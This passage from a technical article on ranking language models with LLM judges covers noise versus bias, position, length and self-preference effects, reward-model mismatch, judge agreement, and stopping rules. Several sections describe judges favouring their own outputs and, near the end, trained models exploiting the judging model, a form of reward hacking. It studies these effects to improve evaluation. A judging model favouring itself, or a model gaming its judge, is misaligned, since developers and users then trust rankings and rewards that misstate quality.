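| Overall accuracy | 70% | 73% |

The biased judge is more accurate and puts the systems in the wrong order. To see why, let ā be the average of its two accuracies and d half the difference between them, counted as positive if the judge favours A. Then

observed win rate = 1/2 + (2ā − 1)(q − 1/2) + d.

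Noise shrinks the true lead proportionally, while bias shifts it by a fixed amount. Here the judge's noise halves A's lead from 0.10 to 0.05, and its bias then subtracts 0.10, leaving A 0.05 behind. The order reverses whenever the bias against the better system exceeds its remaining lead, so closely matched systems are the most likely to be ranked wrongly.

More matches improve the result only with the noisy judge. A comes out ahead with the noisy judge about 79% of the time after 100 matches and about 99% of the time after 1,000. With the biased judge, A's chance of coming out ahead falls from about 16% to less than 0.1%.

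A team that chose its judge by accuracy alone would pick the biased one. Accuracy guarantees the right order only if the error rate is below q − 1/2, because if every error went against A, its measured win rate would be q minus the error rate. In this example, the judge's accuracy must be above 90%. For two systems 10 Elo points apart, where the better one wins 51.4% of matches, it must be above 98.6%, but the highest overall accuracy in the tables above is 93.8%. For close systems, the experimenter needs to know the judge's accuracy separately for the prompts on which each system was better.

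### How small a bias is enough

A difference of a few points in the judge's accuracy can outweigh a real improvement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives a worked example with a judge that marks single responses as pass or fail. The share of responses that are actually good rises from 63% with the old system to 65% with the new one. The judge passes 90% of good responses (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity).

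If those rates hold for both systems, the judge passes 58.55% of the old system's responses and 60.25% of the new system's. The measured gain shrinks to 1.7 points, but the new system still scores higher. If the judge instead recognises only 87% of the new system's good responses, it passes 58.30% of all the new system's responses, and the real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. A drop in sensitivity of about 2.6 points for the new system would be enough to hide the gain.

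This result is calculated rather than measured, but its assumptions are not extreme. The judge is still right on about 92% of the old system's responses and 90% of the new system's, and few teams would notice that difference in a validation test.

### Position, length and family

Position, length and family preference biases all appear in real leaderboard data. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimated the three together from GPT-4's verdicts and grades on MT-Bench responses by adding a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives their estimates and the win rate each implies in an otherwise even match.

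| Feature of the response | Estimate | Win rate in an even match | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes first rather than second | −0.165 | 46% | −29 |
| Is one standard deviation longer | +0.163 | 54% | +28 |
| Comes from the judge's own provider | +0.411 | 60% | +71 |

Position bias does harm mainly when the schedule puts some systems second more often than others. If each system comes first in half of its matches, the judge's preference for the second response adds noise but favors no system. In the MT-Bench data, however, Claude-v1 came second far more often than first, and Llama-13B came first far more often than second. A system that comes second in 80% of its matches would gain about 17 Elo points from a bias of this size, whatever the quality of its responses.

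Swapping the order doesn't remove length bias, because a wordy system is wordy in both positions. An advantage of 28 points is as large as A's whole observed lead under the 70% judge. This fits what Xu and colleagues found on AlpacaEval, where correcting for length improved the ranking more than adding matches did. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) covers a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's judgment 36.6% of the time, and recasting the answer as a comprehensive list did so 39.4% of the time. Reversal rates overstate bias somewhat, since a rewrite can also change an answer's quality and a judge may reverse its judgment without any rewrite.

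The estimate for family preference is the largest of the three and the least well supported. Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, and they write in one caption that models from the judge's provider move up after the correction, although removing a bias toward those models should move them down. The interval for position, printed as −0.253 to +0.076, also seems to contain a misprint. It includes zero, but an upper limit of −0.076 would fit both the estimate and the paper's claim that the effect is significant.

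Rankings computed from the same matches with and without the bias terms had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so about one pair of systems in ten changed order. These biases are therefore large enough to affect the ranking, but the comparison doesn't include human votes that could show which ranking is better.

### When the winner depends on the judge

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench and then grade all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each column of the table gives one judge's average grades, with the highest in bold.

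| System | Qwen as judge | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **8.02** | 8.98 | 8.20 | **9.88** | **8.68** |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | **8.67** | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude | 7.96 | **9.06** | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen | **8.02** | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Gemini wins under two judges and ties for first under a third, Claude wins when Llama is the judge, and GPT wins when it is the judge. Qwen ties for first when it is the judge and comes last under every other judge. Qwen's grades for the five systems differ by only 0.15 points, less than the margin of error, so it can barely tell them apart.

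In the same table, GPT appears to favour its own answers over Gemini's, but Gemini does not appear to favour its own over GPT's. GPT put itself 0.47 points ahead of Gemini, while the other four judges put Gemini ahead of GPT by 0.11 to 0.19. Gemini gave itself a lead of 0.17 over GPT, the same as Llama gave it, and Claude placed Gemini above itself. However, 80 questions are too few to settle whether either model favours its own answers.

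Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues then separated the sources of uncertainty in a system's average grade. With n questions, m responses to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of K_total, the variance of the average is

σ²(question)/n + σ²(response)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (K_total − K)/(K_total − 1).

The first three terms are noise and shrink as the test grows. The last, the judge term, depends only on how many of the judges take part. For GPT-5.2's grades with one judge and one response per question, the noise terms add up to 0.016 and the judge term is 0.339. Ten times as many questions would cut the noise to 0.0016 and leave the judge term unchanged.

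Those figures exaggerate the danger to the ranking. Much of the judge term reflects leniency, such as adding a point to every system's grade, and only the part that differs between systems changes the order. A more direct measure is how often the winner differs from the system with the highest average across the whole panel. With five judgments per question, this happened in 51% of repeated trials that used a single randomly chosen judge, and in 20% when each new response went to the next judge in a fixed rotation. The tournament equivalent would be to rotate the judges across matches so that all judges compare each pair of systems equally often.

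The problem was much smaller on MindEval, a test of mental-health support with 50 scenarios, where four of the five judges produced the same ranking. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues suggest that its detailed grading criteria may leave less room for a judge's preferences. On both tests, they compare the judges with the panel's average rather than with human labels, so they would not detect a bias that all five judges share.

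### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge shows self-preference when it favors its own responses more than their quality justifies, so measuring this requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs higher than others that human annotators consider equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other writers' with some accuracy. To look for a cause, the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, and self-preference rose and fell with it. Hiding the names of the systems from a judge may therefore not be enough to prevent the bias.

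Using human ratings as the standard is complicated because a model and a person may use the same scale differently. If a judge gives everyone an 8 where experts give a 6, its grades will be too high for itself and everyone else. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to separate this general leniency from self-bias, drawing on expert ratings and nine judges on more than 5,000 prompts and responses. It counts a judge as self-biased only if the judge is more generous to itself than to others of the same quality.

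Questions with a single correct answer don't need a rating scale. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used such tasks to split self-preference into a justified part, where the judge's own answer is right, and a harmful part, where it is wrong. Even the harmful part can arise without bias toward the judge's own output, because a model that got a question wrong probably makes the same error when it judges, and would prefer that wrong answer whoever had written it.

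*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* separates self-preference from general judging errors by comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference were still statistically significant after this comparison.

The innocent explanation matters for understanding language models, but even if it is correct, the tournament results are still biased. Suppose a judge has no preference for its own text, but is right 85% of the time on questions it answered correctly and 60% of the time on those it didn't. In matches where only one side has the right answer, the judge is then 85% accurate when its own system is right and 60% accurate when the opponent is. This is equivalent to the biased judge described earlier, with d = 0.125. Against an equally good opponent, the judge's system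 would win 62.5% of these matches, a lead of 89 Elo points that comes entirely from the judge and its system making the same mistakes.

In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges "prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do". If this is a relative increase, a model whose responses people chose in 40% of matches would choose its own responses in 68%, a difference of about 200 Elo points. That would be far larger than the effects Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023. Some of the difference may come from judges and voters using different criteria. A judge that gives accuracy more weight than voters do will favour accurate systems, which may include itself.

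Other results show less bias. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) tested judges on stories by models trained to have different characters. The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and the models, so a published figure can't replace testing the judge being used.

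The usual precaution is to leave out each judge's verdicts on its own system. Caura.ai did this with 12 models that answered 420 questions and judged one another. According to *Caura.ai Introduces PeerRank* (2026), a press release, peer ratings correlated at 0.90 with objective accuracy, compared with 0.54 for self-ratings. Self-preference probably explains only part of the gap. Each self-rating comes from a different judge, so differences in leniency also lower the correlation for self-ratings. They affect peer ratings less because mostly the same judges rate each model.

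### Agreement between judges

Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement does not reliably show that an answer is correct, whether among several judges or among one model's repeated answers.

Agreement between judges is informative only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of pairs and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous verdict is correct 93% of the time. Suppose instead that on 20% of pairs all three make the same mistake, such as preferring a long and confident wrong answer, and that on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. They are now unanimous on 74% of pairs instead of 37%, but a unanimous verdict is correct only 73% of the time.

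A high rate of agreement can therefore mean that the judges share mistakes. The two panels look the same if we compare only the accuracy of their individual judges, and the less reliable panel looks better if we compare only their agreement rates. The experimenter needs reference labels on the unanimous pairs to tell them apart. A reward model and generative judges from different developers may share fewer mistakes, but the experimenter has to check that against the labels too.

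### Systems that reward models overrate

A reward model writes no responses, so it can't prefer its own, but it can still favour particular systems. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score many systems' responses to the 805 AlpacaEval questions, then compared the average scores with the systems' Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. The two generally rose together, but some systems scored far higher than human votes would justify. Developers had trained all of these overrated systems further on preference data.

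The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Gemma model with extra training of this kind. Its Arena rating was 1216, compared with 1272 for GPT-4o-mini, which implies that people would prefer it in about 42% of matches. The paper measures how far a reward model departs from that figure with a *mismatch degree*:

mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P),

where P is the win rate that the human ratings imply and P̂ is the win rate according to the reward model. The denominator is the largest departure possible, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model had a mismatch of 0.639 on this pair. Working backwards, it must have given the Gemma model about 79% of the wins, turning a deficit of 56 Elo points into a lead of about 230.

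The extra training seems to have caused the larger mismatch. Skywork's reward model had a mismatch of only 0.155 when it compared GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it. Three of the other four reward models also had mismatches above 0.5 for the SimPO version, and the fourth had 0.162.

To correct the bias, Zhu, Tan and colleagues add a constant, Δ, to all the overrated system's scores, chosen so that the reward model's average win rate matches the human one. Suppose the system leads its opponent by 3.0 and 1.0 points on two prompts and trails by 0.5 on a third. The sigmoid of these differences averages 69%. Setting Δ to −1.6 lowers the average to 42% and changes only the second verdict, which was fairly close, from a win to a loss. They applied this correction to responses to 20,000 prompts and retrained the reward model on the corrected verdicts.

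Retraining Skywork's model on the corrected verdicts reduced its mismatch from 0.639 to 0.03 and raised its accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 71.5%. Retraining on the uncorrected verdicts left accuracy at 70.0%, so the correction accounts for nearly all of the gain. Training on 55,000 real Arena votes instead left the mismatch at 0.459 and lowered RM-Bench accuracy to 60.4%, perhaps because those votes included few matches with the overrated system.

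Part of the bias came from formatting. Before the correction, emojis appeared in more than twice as many of the reward model's preferred responses as its rejected ones. Afterwards, they appeared in 313 rejected responses and 193 preferred ones. This may be an overcorrection, since the offset penalises everything the overrated system tends to do, whether or not people dislike it. A single offset is also imprecise, because the mismatch ranges from 0.322 on maths and reasoning prompts to 0.894 on factual questions. Using a separate offset for each category raised RM-Bench accuracy by a further 0.9 points.

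Generative judges can have the same bias. Zhu, Tan and colleagues had six of them compare the SimPO model with DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. Based on human ratings, DeepSeek-V3 should win about 71% of the time.

| Generative judge | Wins for DeepSeek-V3 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 338 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500 | 0.296 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 563 | 0.204 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 570 | 0.143 |
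| DeepSeek-R1 | 783 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | 762 | 0.070 |

The worst judge, Skywork's, was trained on preference pairs, as reward models are. The best two, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, were reasoning models, and both gave DeepSeek-V3 slightly more wins than people would have. The bias was nearly as large in Qwen3-8B, which has a different developer, as in DeepSeek-R1, which may have favoured its own developer's model. The results suggest that this bias depends more on a judge's training than on whether it returns a number or writes a verdict.

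### Judging a system trained on the same scores

The bias is likely to be worst when the reward model that judges a system also helped to train it. A response's score combines its real quality with the reward model's error, and training for high scores tends to increase both.

Suppose, for example, that quality and error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developer of system A writes 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. On average, that response scores 2.5 points above an ordinary one. Quality and error contribute equally to the scores, so half of this gain is error and the true improvement is 1.25. The developer of system B improves its responses by 1.6 without using the reward model.

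B is better than A on about 61% of prompts. But if the reward model that chose A's responses also judges the tournament, A wins about 71% of the matches, with an average score of 2.5 to B's 1.6. The reward model chose responses that it overrates, and it makes the same errors when it judges the matches. Training the language model itself on this reward can increase the effect over many rounds. A generative judge would have the same problem if its verdicts had been used as the reward.

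Switching to a different reward model solves this only if the new model makes different mistakes. If its errors were uncorrelated with the first model's, it would give A an average of 1.25 and B 1.6, which is the right order. But if the correlation were above about 0.28, it would still score A higher. A correlation that high is quite plausible, because reward models often learn from overlapping datasets, and four of the five in *CHARM* greatly overrated the same system. Before accepting a new reward model as judge, the team should compare its training data with the old model's and check its verdicts on A's responses against human votes.

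## What it means when the tournament converges

Convergence in a tournament can mean that the ratings stop moving as the team adds matches, that a rerun gives the same order, that two different judges agree on the order, or that a system trained on the results stops improving. Any of these can happen even when the ranking is wrong.

| What has settled | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
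| The ratings, as matches accumulate | The judge's average preference on these prompts | Whether the judge prefers the better system |
| The order, across reruns | Chance has little effect on the order | Whether the same bias decided every run |
| The order, across judges | The order doesn't depend on one judge's peculiarities | Whether the judges share a bias |
| The scores of a system in training | More training no longer raises this judge's scores | Whether the system is good, or the judge can't separate its outputs, or the system has learned to exploit the judge |

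### Ratings settle on the judge's average preference

As matches on new prompts accumulate, a system's share of wins approaches the probability that the judge picks it on a prompt from the same source. With two systems, the gap between their fitted ratings is that share converted to the rating scale. A system's quality affects its rating only by affecting how often the judge picks it.

The biased judge from the previous section picks A in 45% of matches, although A gives the better response on 60% of prompts. This is what a team would typically see:

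| Matches | 95% interval for A's win rate | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 to 0.55 | Either system could be ahead |
| 1,000 | 0.42 to 0.48 | B is ahead |
| 10,000 | 0.44 to 0.46 | B is firmly ahead |

None of the intervals includes the true figure of 0.60. After 100 matches, the result doesn't settle whether A or B is better, but after 10,000 it clearly and wrongly favors B. The ratings settle with B about 35 Elo points ahead, when A should lead by 70.

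The settled rating also depends on the mix of prompts, so two tournaments can rank A and B differently while both accurately reflect the same judge's preferences. Suppose a judge picks A on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If half the prompts are coding and half are writing, A's win rate settles at 55%. If only a fifth are coding, it settles at 46% and B comes out ahead.

A chart of the ratings can flatten long before they are precise, because each new match counts for less as the total grows. For two evenly matched systems that have played 1,000 matches, another 100 will typically move the fitted gap by about 3 Elo points, while the 95% margin of error is still more than 20 points either way. The margin of error is therefore a better guide to convergence than how much the ratings move. In sequential Elo, where ratings depend on match order, the gap between two evenly matched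 systems never settles if K is set to 32. Its standard deviation stays at about 75 points however many matches they play.

### When a rerun gives the same order

A rerun tests only the parts of the tournament that it changes. If the team shows the same responses to the same judge, it learns how much the judge's verdicts vary. If it generates new responses from the same systems, it also captures how much their writing varies, and new prompts show how much the results depend on which prompts were sampled. None of these reruns tests the judge's bias, because it is the same in all of them.

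The worse judge can give more reproducible results. The noisy judge from the previous section picks A in 54% of matches, so it gets the order right in the long run, but two separate runs of 100 matches produce the same leader about 67% of the time. The biased judge picks A in 45% of matches, which is further from an even split, so two such runs agree about 73% of the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 prompted judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. For 16 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in the output, and swapped the order of the responses. Two judges were almost perfectly repeatable but strongly biased by position. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, yet responses in one position won about 69% of the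 matches it judged. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and responses in one position won about 62% of its matches. Qwen 3 8B also had the lowest accuracy of all 21 judges on JudgeBench, at 64.5%.

Position bias is unusually easy to find, because swapping the order of the responses exposes it. But a judge that always favours confident answers would pass both the rerun and the swap. Length bias could also go undetected, although Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict for any of their judges. They used one judging prompt and measured this only on MT-Bench. Other studies have found clear length effects, so a team needs to measure this for its own judge.

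High repeatability depends partly on the judge's settings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. A scalar reward model's verdicts don't vary with the run or the presentation order, so it will look at least as stable as any generative judge in this kind of test, whether or not it ranks better.

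Rerunning the tournament is still worthwhile because, if the order changes, the team knows that chance or some change in the set-up has affected it. A commercial judge may itself have changed, since providers sometimes update hosted models without notice.

### When different judges give the same order

Han and Kim tested how informative agreement between judges is by having five judges decide 4,000 matches between nine systems. The matches came from Chatbot Arena, where users had voted on each one between April and July 2025. Each judge saw every match in both presentation orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis before collecting the main results.

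The judges were predicted to disagree often with individual votes but still rank the systems much as the voters did. They did often disagree with individual votes. The median Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when perfect, was only 0.22. But their rankings matched the voters' less closely than predicted. The median Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.67, below the preset threshold of 0.8, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A tau of 0.89 means that 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems are in the voters' order, while 0.17 means that only 21 are.

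Han and Kim then looked at the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a statistically significant preference. They drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 matches for each pair. A judge reached a stable correct direction if, at one of those sizes, at least 95% of the samples favoured the system that the voters preferred.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Significant conclusions, out of 23 | Correct conclusions | Pairs with no stable correct direction |
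|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 | 16 |

GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs, or 70% of the total. On seven of them, it reached a significant conclusion in favour of the wrong system, and more matches would probably have strengthened that conclusion. On the other nine, the systems were too close for it to reach a significant conclusion.

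Good judges needed few matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on each of the 22 pairs they got right, whereas human votes needed 50 or more on eight of the 23 pairs. Consistency across presentation orders was an unreliable guide to a judge's quality. Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts changed least often when the order changed, but its ranking was further from the voters' than Haiku's. Repeatability across runs was a better guide. Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times on every repeated match, Haiku on 94% of them and Luna on 81%. However, Haiku and Flash-Lite ran at temperature 0, which may explain part of the difference.

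A team without human votes might require a second judge from another provider to confirm each conclusion. Han and Kim tried this with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of those that two judges shared. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna and either of the other judges shared a conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of those were correct. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one they both got wrong, so requiring both gave the same 22 correct conclusions as using either alone.

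So disagreement between judges is a useful warning that at least one may be unreliable, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the result is right. For example, the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while voters ranked it seventh. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena which found that in cases where twelve judges all agreed, the human voter still chose the other response about 40% of the time.

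The human labels have a serious weakness, because each match has only one person's vote. All three low-cost judges disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of the matches in which none of them declared a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an odd choice that any sensible judge would contradict, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. Voter noise probably explains a good part of the overlap, because odd votes largely average out over all the matches between two systems (about 120 per pair on average), and at that level the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. The votes also measure what people liked, which may differ from what was correct.

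The study has other limits. The benefit of a second judge depended entirely on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. That may be why Luna did so badly. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some results, citing logistical reasons. With only nine systems, tau is coarse, and random errors alone could have produced any of the five values. The study included no reward model, so it doesn't show whether agreement between a reward model and a generative judge would be more informative.

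### When a settled ranking was also right

The most encouraging evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) used five benchmarks, removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. Each judge compared responses in pairs without access to the correct answers, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned its verdicts into a ranking of 10 to 27 models. The table gives Kendall's tau between this ranking and the ranking by accuracy for four of the judges.

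| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | o3 | phi-4 | gemma-3-27b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as the judge, pairwise ranking put only 6 to 9% of pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. On SimpleQA, where the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, pairwise ranking put about 20% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the judge graded each answer separately as correct or incorrect.

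A weak judge doesn't always rank models well by comparing pairs of answers. On SimpleQA, the rankings that phi-4 and gemma-3-27b produced this way were not much better than chance. Gemma did far better when it graded answers one at a time, with a tau of 0.67, even though it marked 91% of attempted answers correct. The few answers it rejected came mostly from the weakest models, which was enough to put the models in roughly the right order.

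The pairwise rankings were surprisingly accurate, given that both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of the comparisons. The judge could not choose by correctness on those pairs, yet a ranking based only on them still had a tau of 0.68 with accuracy. Something else in the answers must therefore have been related to the models' ability.

Remeli and Hardt identified one such cue, which they call echo. Some models keep writing after their final answer, repeating it or inventing new questions. To test whether this affected the verdicts, they took 500 pairs of answers without echo and added repeated text to one answer in each pair. The o3 judge originally chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when they added echo to the first answer and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. They found no clear effect when exactly one answer was correct, but that test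 covered only 108 pairs and could have missed a moderate effect.

Echo is irrelevant to whether an answer is correct, so a preference against it is a bias in the sense used here. But weaker models echoed more, so the bias favoured the better models, which means the bias term *d* in the previous section's formula had the right sign. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's own model family changed the rankings only slightly.

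This should carry over to open-ended tasks if quality depends largely on facts or reasoning that the judge can check, as in an explanation of a known proof. It also helps if the systems differ widely in ability. On BIG-Bench Hard they ranged from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4o. Remeli and Hardt had left out models within one percentage point of another's accuracy, but restoring them on GSM8K lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. The judging prompt may matter too. The judge had to pick the answer more likely to be correct, and style can influence its verdict more if it is told to pick the better response instead.

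The result is less likely to hold for a poem or a business plan, where no fact determines which response is better and the judge must rely more on appearances. It may also fail when developers have trained a system to win comparisons, because training can make its responses look better without improving its ability. For example, reward models rated the Gemma model with SimPO training far above its human ratings. Remeli and Hardt did not test open-ended tasks or systems trained to exploit a judge. They also note that a pairwise ranking is relative, so the top system may still be bad at the task.

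### When a system trained on tournament results stops improving

Developers can also use a tournament to train a language model, by making the winning responses more likely. The reward curve may have little connection with quality, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned all it can.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, the model in training writes eight responses to each query, and the responses compete in one or more knockout tournaments. A response earns a point for each win. The method rescales the points so that the highest total becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. In a single knockout, the totals are always 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the average reward after rescaling is always 0.29, however much the responses improve. The model also earns a separate reward for correct formatting, so its total reward can rise while it learns the format and then go flat.

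*Tournament-GRPO* warns that the tournament reward is not a reliable indicator of convergence, and it measures progress on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. The untrained model scored 32.1, the best tournament version reached 55.1 after two passes through the training data, and the best of the other reward methods reached 50.7. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both judged the training tournaments and scored the benchmark reports, so some of the gain may come from learning to write reports that this judge rates highly. The paper reports that tests with other judge settings also favoured the method.

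Even the separate test did not show clearly when to stop training. With three knockouts per query, the score fell from 52.3 at training step 600 to 47.8 at step 1,100, while with four it rose from 46.3 to 55.0. A team that compared the two settings at step 600 would have chosen the one that did worse later. Such different results from neighbouring settings suggest that chance differences between training runs also affected the scores.

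*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) gave the model in training an Elo rating that changed as it competed against three other models. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters judged the matches. The method favoured opponents with ratings close to the model's own, and a temperature setting controlled how strongly it favoured them. At the lowest temperature, the model reached a rating of 2400, the highest in the experiment, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. At a moderate temperature, it reached only 2300 but continued to do well on AlpacaEval.

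Zhao and colleagues say the drop came when the main opponent, Qwen3-8B, itself deteriorated. That is hard to reconcile with their method, because they generated and stored all the opponents' responses before training. A more likely explanation is that the trained model became too specialised in beating one fixed opponent according to one judge. If Qwen3-8B kept its starting rating of 2000, a settled rating of 2400 for the trained model would mean that the training judge picked it as the winner in about 91% of their matches.

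Length may have been part of the problem. The main version raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 33.4% to 51.2% in 500 steps, but the length-corrected win rate rose only from 33.6% to 38.0%. A response more than 300 words longer than the opposing response earned no reward, but this cap still left room for moderate padding.

Training can also stall because the judge can't tell good responses from slightly better ones. Zhao and colleagues tested their judge on creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. When two pieces were one grade apart, the judge picked the better one only 55.1% of the time. By the formula for a noisy judge, that leaves about a tenth of the signal a perfect judge would give. The signal disappears when all of a model's responses to a prompt win, or all of them lose, because the training method learns from differences between them. A flat curve can therefore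 come from a judge that is too weak or an opponent that is too easy.

By contrast, when a model exploits the judge used in training, that judge's scores can rise while an independent judge's scores eventually fall. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern and found that the decline was less severe when the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict.

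Developers can tell many of these cases apart by saving versions of the model during training and testing them with an independent judge or, better, human votes. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the independent measure falls, the model is probably exploiting the judge. If the training scores are flat but the independent measure is still rising, it is too early to stop. If both are flat, the model may have reached its limit, or neither judge may detect the remaining differences. People can then compare earlier and later responses directly.

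### A stopping rule and what to report with it

A tournament's stopping rule should establish when more matches with the same judge are unlikely to change the decision. Before starting, the team chooses the smallest rating gap that matters, the largest number of prompts it can run, and a few points at which to check the results. Checking more often raises the chance of naming a false leader. If the judge has no preference between two systems, the team will still name a leader about 14% of the time if it tests at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches. Requiring 99% confidence at each of the five checks keeps that rate below 5%.

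The tournament then runs as follows:

1. Run a batch of new prompts in which every pair of systems meets on every prompt, in both presentation orders if the judge reads the two responses together.
2. Resample whole prompts 10,000 times and refit the ratings each time.
3. Treat a pair as ordered if at least 99.5% of the resamples put the same system ahead.
4. Treat a pair as tied for practical purposes if the 99% interval for its gap lies entirely within the smallest gap that matters.
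5. Stop when every pair that affects the decision is ordered or tied, or when the prompts run out. List any remaining pairs as unresolved.

The third step adapts Han and Kim's resampling test, using the judge's preference instead of the voters'. The 99.5% threshold applies to one pair at a time, so a team that needs every position in a long ranking to be right should set it higher.

Close pairs can take many prompts to resolve. To rule out a gap of more than 20 Elo points (a 52.9% win rate), the team needs about 2,000 prompts even if the observed split is exactly even. If the decision doesn't depend on that pair, it is better to leave it unresolved.

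The rule controls noise and does nothing about bias. With the biased judge, it would typically stop after about 700 prompts and declare B the winner. The results therefore need several other figures beside them:

- the source and number of prompts, the judge's exact version and settings, and the dates of the run
- the rating gaps with their intervals, and the unresolved pairs
- the judge's agreement with itself over at least three runs, together with its position bias
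- a second judge's ranking, with the number of pairs on which both judges reached a clear conclusion and the number on which those conclusions agreed
- the judge's agreement with human votes or verified answers, or a plain statement that nobody has checked it

Norman and colleagues recommend a similar set of checks, including tests on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. One benchmark is not enough, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of their 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. They suggest a limit of 0.10 for position bias, which still lets one position win 60% of the time. That is too lenient for comparing closely matched systems unless each system appears equally often in both positions.

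They also recommend reporting kappa beside raw agreement, because judges that matched about 85% of human preferences on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance doesn't explain the whole difference, since 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78 if three verdicts were equally likely. The rest probably comes from ties, which the raw agreement figure leaves out and kappa appears to include, so both measures should cover the same pairs.

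After 2,000 prompts, a team using the biased judge could accurately report that "this judge preferred B in 55% of matches, with a 99% interval of 52% to 58%", but not that B is the better system.

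## Checking and correcting the result with human labels

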